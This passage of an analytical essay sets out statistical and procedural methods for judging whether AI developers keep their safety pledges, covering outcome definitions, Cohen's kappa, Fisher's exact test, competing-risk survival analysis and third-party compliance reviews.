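A company assessed on the White House commitments may get a zero on an item because it failed to act, because it acted without publishing the evidence, or because its documents were too vague. A score of 60% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company broke 40% of its promises. Earning a point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta's work with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

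A score also doesn't measure what the promise changed. Suppose a company meets 18 of the 30 indicators, for a score of 60%. If it already met 15 before signing and would have met two more anyway, the promise accounts for only one of the 18.

An overall grade can hide the withdrawal of a pledge. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ in winter 2025 and again in summer 2026, although Anthropic had removed its promise to pause between the two grades. The grades alone do not show this change, which the institute criticises in its text and recommends reversing.

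### Deciding in advance what counts

Investigators who want to test a promise to withhold dangerous models should define the possible outcomes before they look at any company's record. Otherwise they may choose definitions that favour the result they expect. Breach and withdrawal can keep the meanings they have had so far, as long as investigators judge each breach by the version of the promise then in force. Three other outcomes need definitions that fit AI models:

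- **Adoption:** a company releases a model, or uses it internally, after the model has passed a set level of dangerous ability and without a set minimum of safeguards. The level must be the same for signers and non-signers, or a company could lower its apparent adoption by raising its own threshold.
- **Weakening:** a signer rewrites its promise so that it still exists but allows something the previous version ruled out.
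- **Unclear:** the evidence doesn't settle which outcome occurred.

Applying these definitions to real cases shows where they need more detail:

| Case | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removed its promise to pause | Withdrawal | Recommendations for the industry replaced the promise |
| Google DeepMind let itself justify a release by comparing the added risk with competitors' models | Weakening | The previous version had no such provision |
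| xAI deleted the capability thresholds in its draft framework | Depends on whether a draft counts as a promise | Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks |
| xAI released Grok 4 without publishing its test results | Not a breach of a no-use pledge | xAI had broken a promise to share information |
| OpenAI continued some work on Astra in August 2026 | Unclear | The framework didn't settle whether its halt rule applied yet |

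Investigators also need to save a dated copy of every version of each pledge. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025. One version of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". Neither company explained these changes in a log, so someone reading only the new text would not know that the pledge had become weaker.

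Two people should then classify each case independently, using the same evidence and, where possible, without knowing which company is involved. They should report how often they agreed, but a raw percentage can look better than it is because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa (*κ*) corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the White House study, two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest. If each researcher awarded a point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half of the combinations by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

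Chance agreement is a bigger problem when the outcome is rare. If two coders each find a breach in 5% of cases, they will agree on 90.5% of cases by chance. Actual agreement of 95% would then give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.47. When coders can't resolve a case, the investigators should run the analysis twice, once counting the case as a breach and once not.

### Promises that nobody has had to keep

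A promise to withhold any model above a danger threshold requires no restraint until the developer has such a model. Investigators should therefore record each time a model reached the threshold, and count compliance only in those cases. If 16 companies sign and only three build a model that dangerous, the other 13 provide no evidence about whether signers keep their word.

Similarly, the version of the White House commitments that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. A company that never built such a model had little to comply with, but Wang and colleagues still scored every company on its main model.

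A list of occasions drawn from developers' own announcements could leave out the most important ones. An outside evaluator would need to run the same tests on every company's models and allow for the tests' errors.

### What no breaches among 16 signers would mean

Suppose that all 16 signers have had a model above the threshold, and that none has breached its promise. The upper bound used for signers who all test negative then gives a highest plausible breach rate of:

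1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 17.1%

A perfect record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 17%. The two-sided 95% interval that many researchers prefer has an upper limit of 20.6%.

The limit depends on how many signers have had to keep the promise:

| Signers that have reached the threshold, with no breach | Highest plausible breach rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
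| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Bringing the limit down to 5% would take nearly three times as many companies as have signed the Seoul commitments. If investigators decide that one doubtful case among the 16 signers was a breach, the limit rises from 17% to 26%. If outsiders would discover only half of all breaches, finding none among 16 signers is compatible with a true breach rate of about 34%.

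### Comparing 16 signers with eight non-signers

To judge whether a pledge reduced use, investigators need to know what non-signers did. Suppose that 2 of 16 signers and 4 of 8 non-signers adopt a dangerous model. The rates are 12.5% and 50%, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. With so few companies, chance could have produced much of that gap.

The large-sample test used for the farm trial is unreliable with such small numbers. Fisher's exact test instead counts every way the result could have occurred. It starts from the six companies that adopted and asks how many of them would be signers if signing made no difference. The probability that exactly *k* of the six are signers is:

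C(16, *k*) × C(8, 6 − *k*) ÷ C(24, 6)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* companies from *n*. There are 134,596 ways to choose six companies from 24, and they divide as follows:

| Signers among the six adopters | Probability if signing makes no difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 (the observed result) | 6.2% |
| 3 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 37.9% |
| 5 | 26.0% |
| 6 | 5.9% |

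The chance of seeing two or fewer signers among the six adopters is about 6.9% (one-sided *p* = 0.07). The two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one. Here that adds the case where all six adopters are signers, which raises *p* to 0.13. Neither value is below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

A two-sided test is safer because signers can behave worse than non-signers, as they may have done in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Choosing a one-sided test after seeing the data makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

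A *p* of 0.13 doesn't show that the promise failed. If the true adoption rates were 12.5% and 50%, a study of this size would reach two-sided significance only about 42% of the time. The conclusion could also change if the investigators reclassified just one of the two signers counted as adopters, because *p* would then fall from 0.13 to 0.03. They should therefore publish how they classified every company along with the *p* value.

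### Companies that react to one another

These calculations treat each company's decision as independent, but AI developers watch their rivals closely. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that some made their promises conditional on competitors' conduct. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause within days of each other, both on condition that other companies stopped too.

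If one release leads three rivals to release similar models, an investigator who counts four separate failures will overstate the evidence that pledges fail. Similarly, if sixteen companies all hold back because the leading developer did, their good record depends largely on one decision.

The multiplier for farms in the same cooperative, 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If all 16 signers belong to one group and their decisions have a modest correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 4, so the 16 companies provide about as much information as four independent ones. With no breaches, the highest plausible breach rate rises from 17% to about 53%. Nobody knows the real correlation, so investigators should try several values. They should also record the order and dates of decisions, and repeat the analysis counting each chain of reactions as one event.

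### How long promises last

A simple count of breaches doesn't account for how long each company has had to keep its pledge, and one that signed last month has had little opportunity to break it. Time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, measures the time from each signing until a breach or the end of the study. A signer whose pledge is still intact at the end is "censored", meaning investigators know only that the pledge lasted at least that long.

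The analysis of an AI developer's pledge should usually start when the developer first has a model above the pledge's threshold. If it starts on the day of signing, years in which the pledge required nothing will make the pledge look durable.

A signer that withdraws can no longer commit a breach, so breach and withdrawal are competing outcomes. Suppose that 16 signers all reach the threshold at about the same time and investigators follow them for three years:

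| Year | Bound at the start | Breaches | Withdrawals | Bound at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

To find the chance that a signer commits a breach within three years, multiply the share still bound at the start of each year by the share of those signers that commit a breach that year, and add the results:

(16/16 × 1/16) + (12/16 × 2/12) + (8/16 × 1/8) = 25%

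The same method gives a 50% chance of withdrawal, and only a quarter of the pledges last three years. Because there are so few companies, the 95% confidence interval for the 25% breach rate is wide, from about 7% to 52%.

Analysts often mistakenly treat companies that withdraw as censored, as if they were still bound and investigators had merely lost track of them. This gives a breach rate of 1 − (15/16 × 10/12 × 7/8), or 32%. That figure estimates what the breach rate would have been if nobody could withdraw, and it assumes that the companies that left were no more likely to commit a breach than those that stayed. But companies may withdraw because they are about to do what the pledge forbids.

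Reporting only breaches would be misleading too. If withdrawing became easier, the breach rate could fall while more companies released dangerous models. Investigators should give both figures and record when each promise became weaker, since a signer that has rewritten its promise three times may have few commitments left.

### What to compare signers with

Even a clear difference between signers and non-signers could be due to self-selection, and there are too few AI developers to use most of the methods that deal with it in larger groups. Investigators can make three comparisons, each with a serious weakness.

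Signers are hard to compare with non-signers because few non-signers can build the most advanced models. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments. Both are Chinese and work under different laws from most signers, and DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies. A company that is further behind may avoid releasing a dangerous model because it can't build one, which would make the signers look worse by comparison. Both non-signers also received higher overall scores than Mistral, which had signed, but this shows how much signers differ from one another and is weak evidence about the effect of signing.

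Comparing a company's conduct before and after it signed a pledge removes many differences in culture, country and business. But before 2023 no company had a model near the highest thresholds to release, so releases of such models would appear to rise after signing even if the pledge prevented some. The law has also changed. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company that keeps its pledge today may be doing so because the law requires it.

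The third option is to compare a developer's models just above a threshold with those just below it. Suppose a developer releases five models below the threshold and three above it, and each of the three waits longer for release than any of the five. If the threshold made no difference, the chance of that pattern would be 1 in 56. But the models above the threshold are also more dangerous, and a cautious company might have delayed them even without a pledge. The developer also judges which side of the threshold a model falls on, so it could classify a model it wants to release quickly as just below.

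Developers could provide better evidence by giving an outsider a dated release plan before they run the threshold tests. If a company planned to release a model in March but withheld it until June after the tests, the outsider would have some evidence of what would have happened otherwise. A company might submit an unrealistically early date to look cautious, so the outsider would also need to see ordinary business records, such as budgets and customer agreements. Even then, the company might have delayed because of the test results themselves rather than the promise. Records of its discussions could help separate the two, for instance by showing that managers wanted to release the model but held back because of the published rule.

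### What outside evaluators would need to see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and standard audits don't exist. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check compliance inside the companies. It distinguishes these reviews from adequacy reviews, which judge whether a framework is good enough to control the danger and which a compliant company could still fail.

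Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into a list of specific controls that a reviewer can check. They describe four kinds of evidence: documents on how the company is organised, internal reports on its procedures, interviews with staff, and access to its models and technical systems. A reviewer who saw only organisation charts could confirm that a safety committee exists, but not that it ever considered a particular model.

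To test whether a promise prevented use, evaluators would need:

- every version of the promise, with dates and the reasons for changes;
- a list of all models near or above the threshold, including those used only inside the company, with the dates of testing, first internal use and release;
- test results with and without safeguards, and the methods that testers used to draw out dangerous abilities;
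- the release plan from before the tests, the safety staff's recommendation and the final decision;
- reports from employees who suspected a breach.

The reports the law requires from developers don't cover most of what is needed to test their pledges. The Future of Life Institute says California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. Releasing a model that a developer had pledged not to release might cause no such incident. In the institute's survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

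Evaluators must also be free to publish what they find. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Suppose reviewers examine ten companies and find breaches at three, but two of those three block publication. The public would see one breach among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true figure was 30%. Listing each review in a public register before it starts would at least reveal that two were missing.

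A careless or dishonest reviewer with access to a company's secrets could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that reviewers read sensitive documents in a secure room and that the company log every file they open. The statistical tests use only the dates, whether each model reached the threshold, and how the evaluators classified what the company did next, so evaluators don't have to publish any of the sensitive material.
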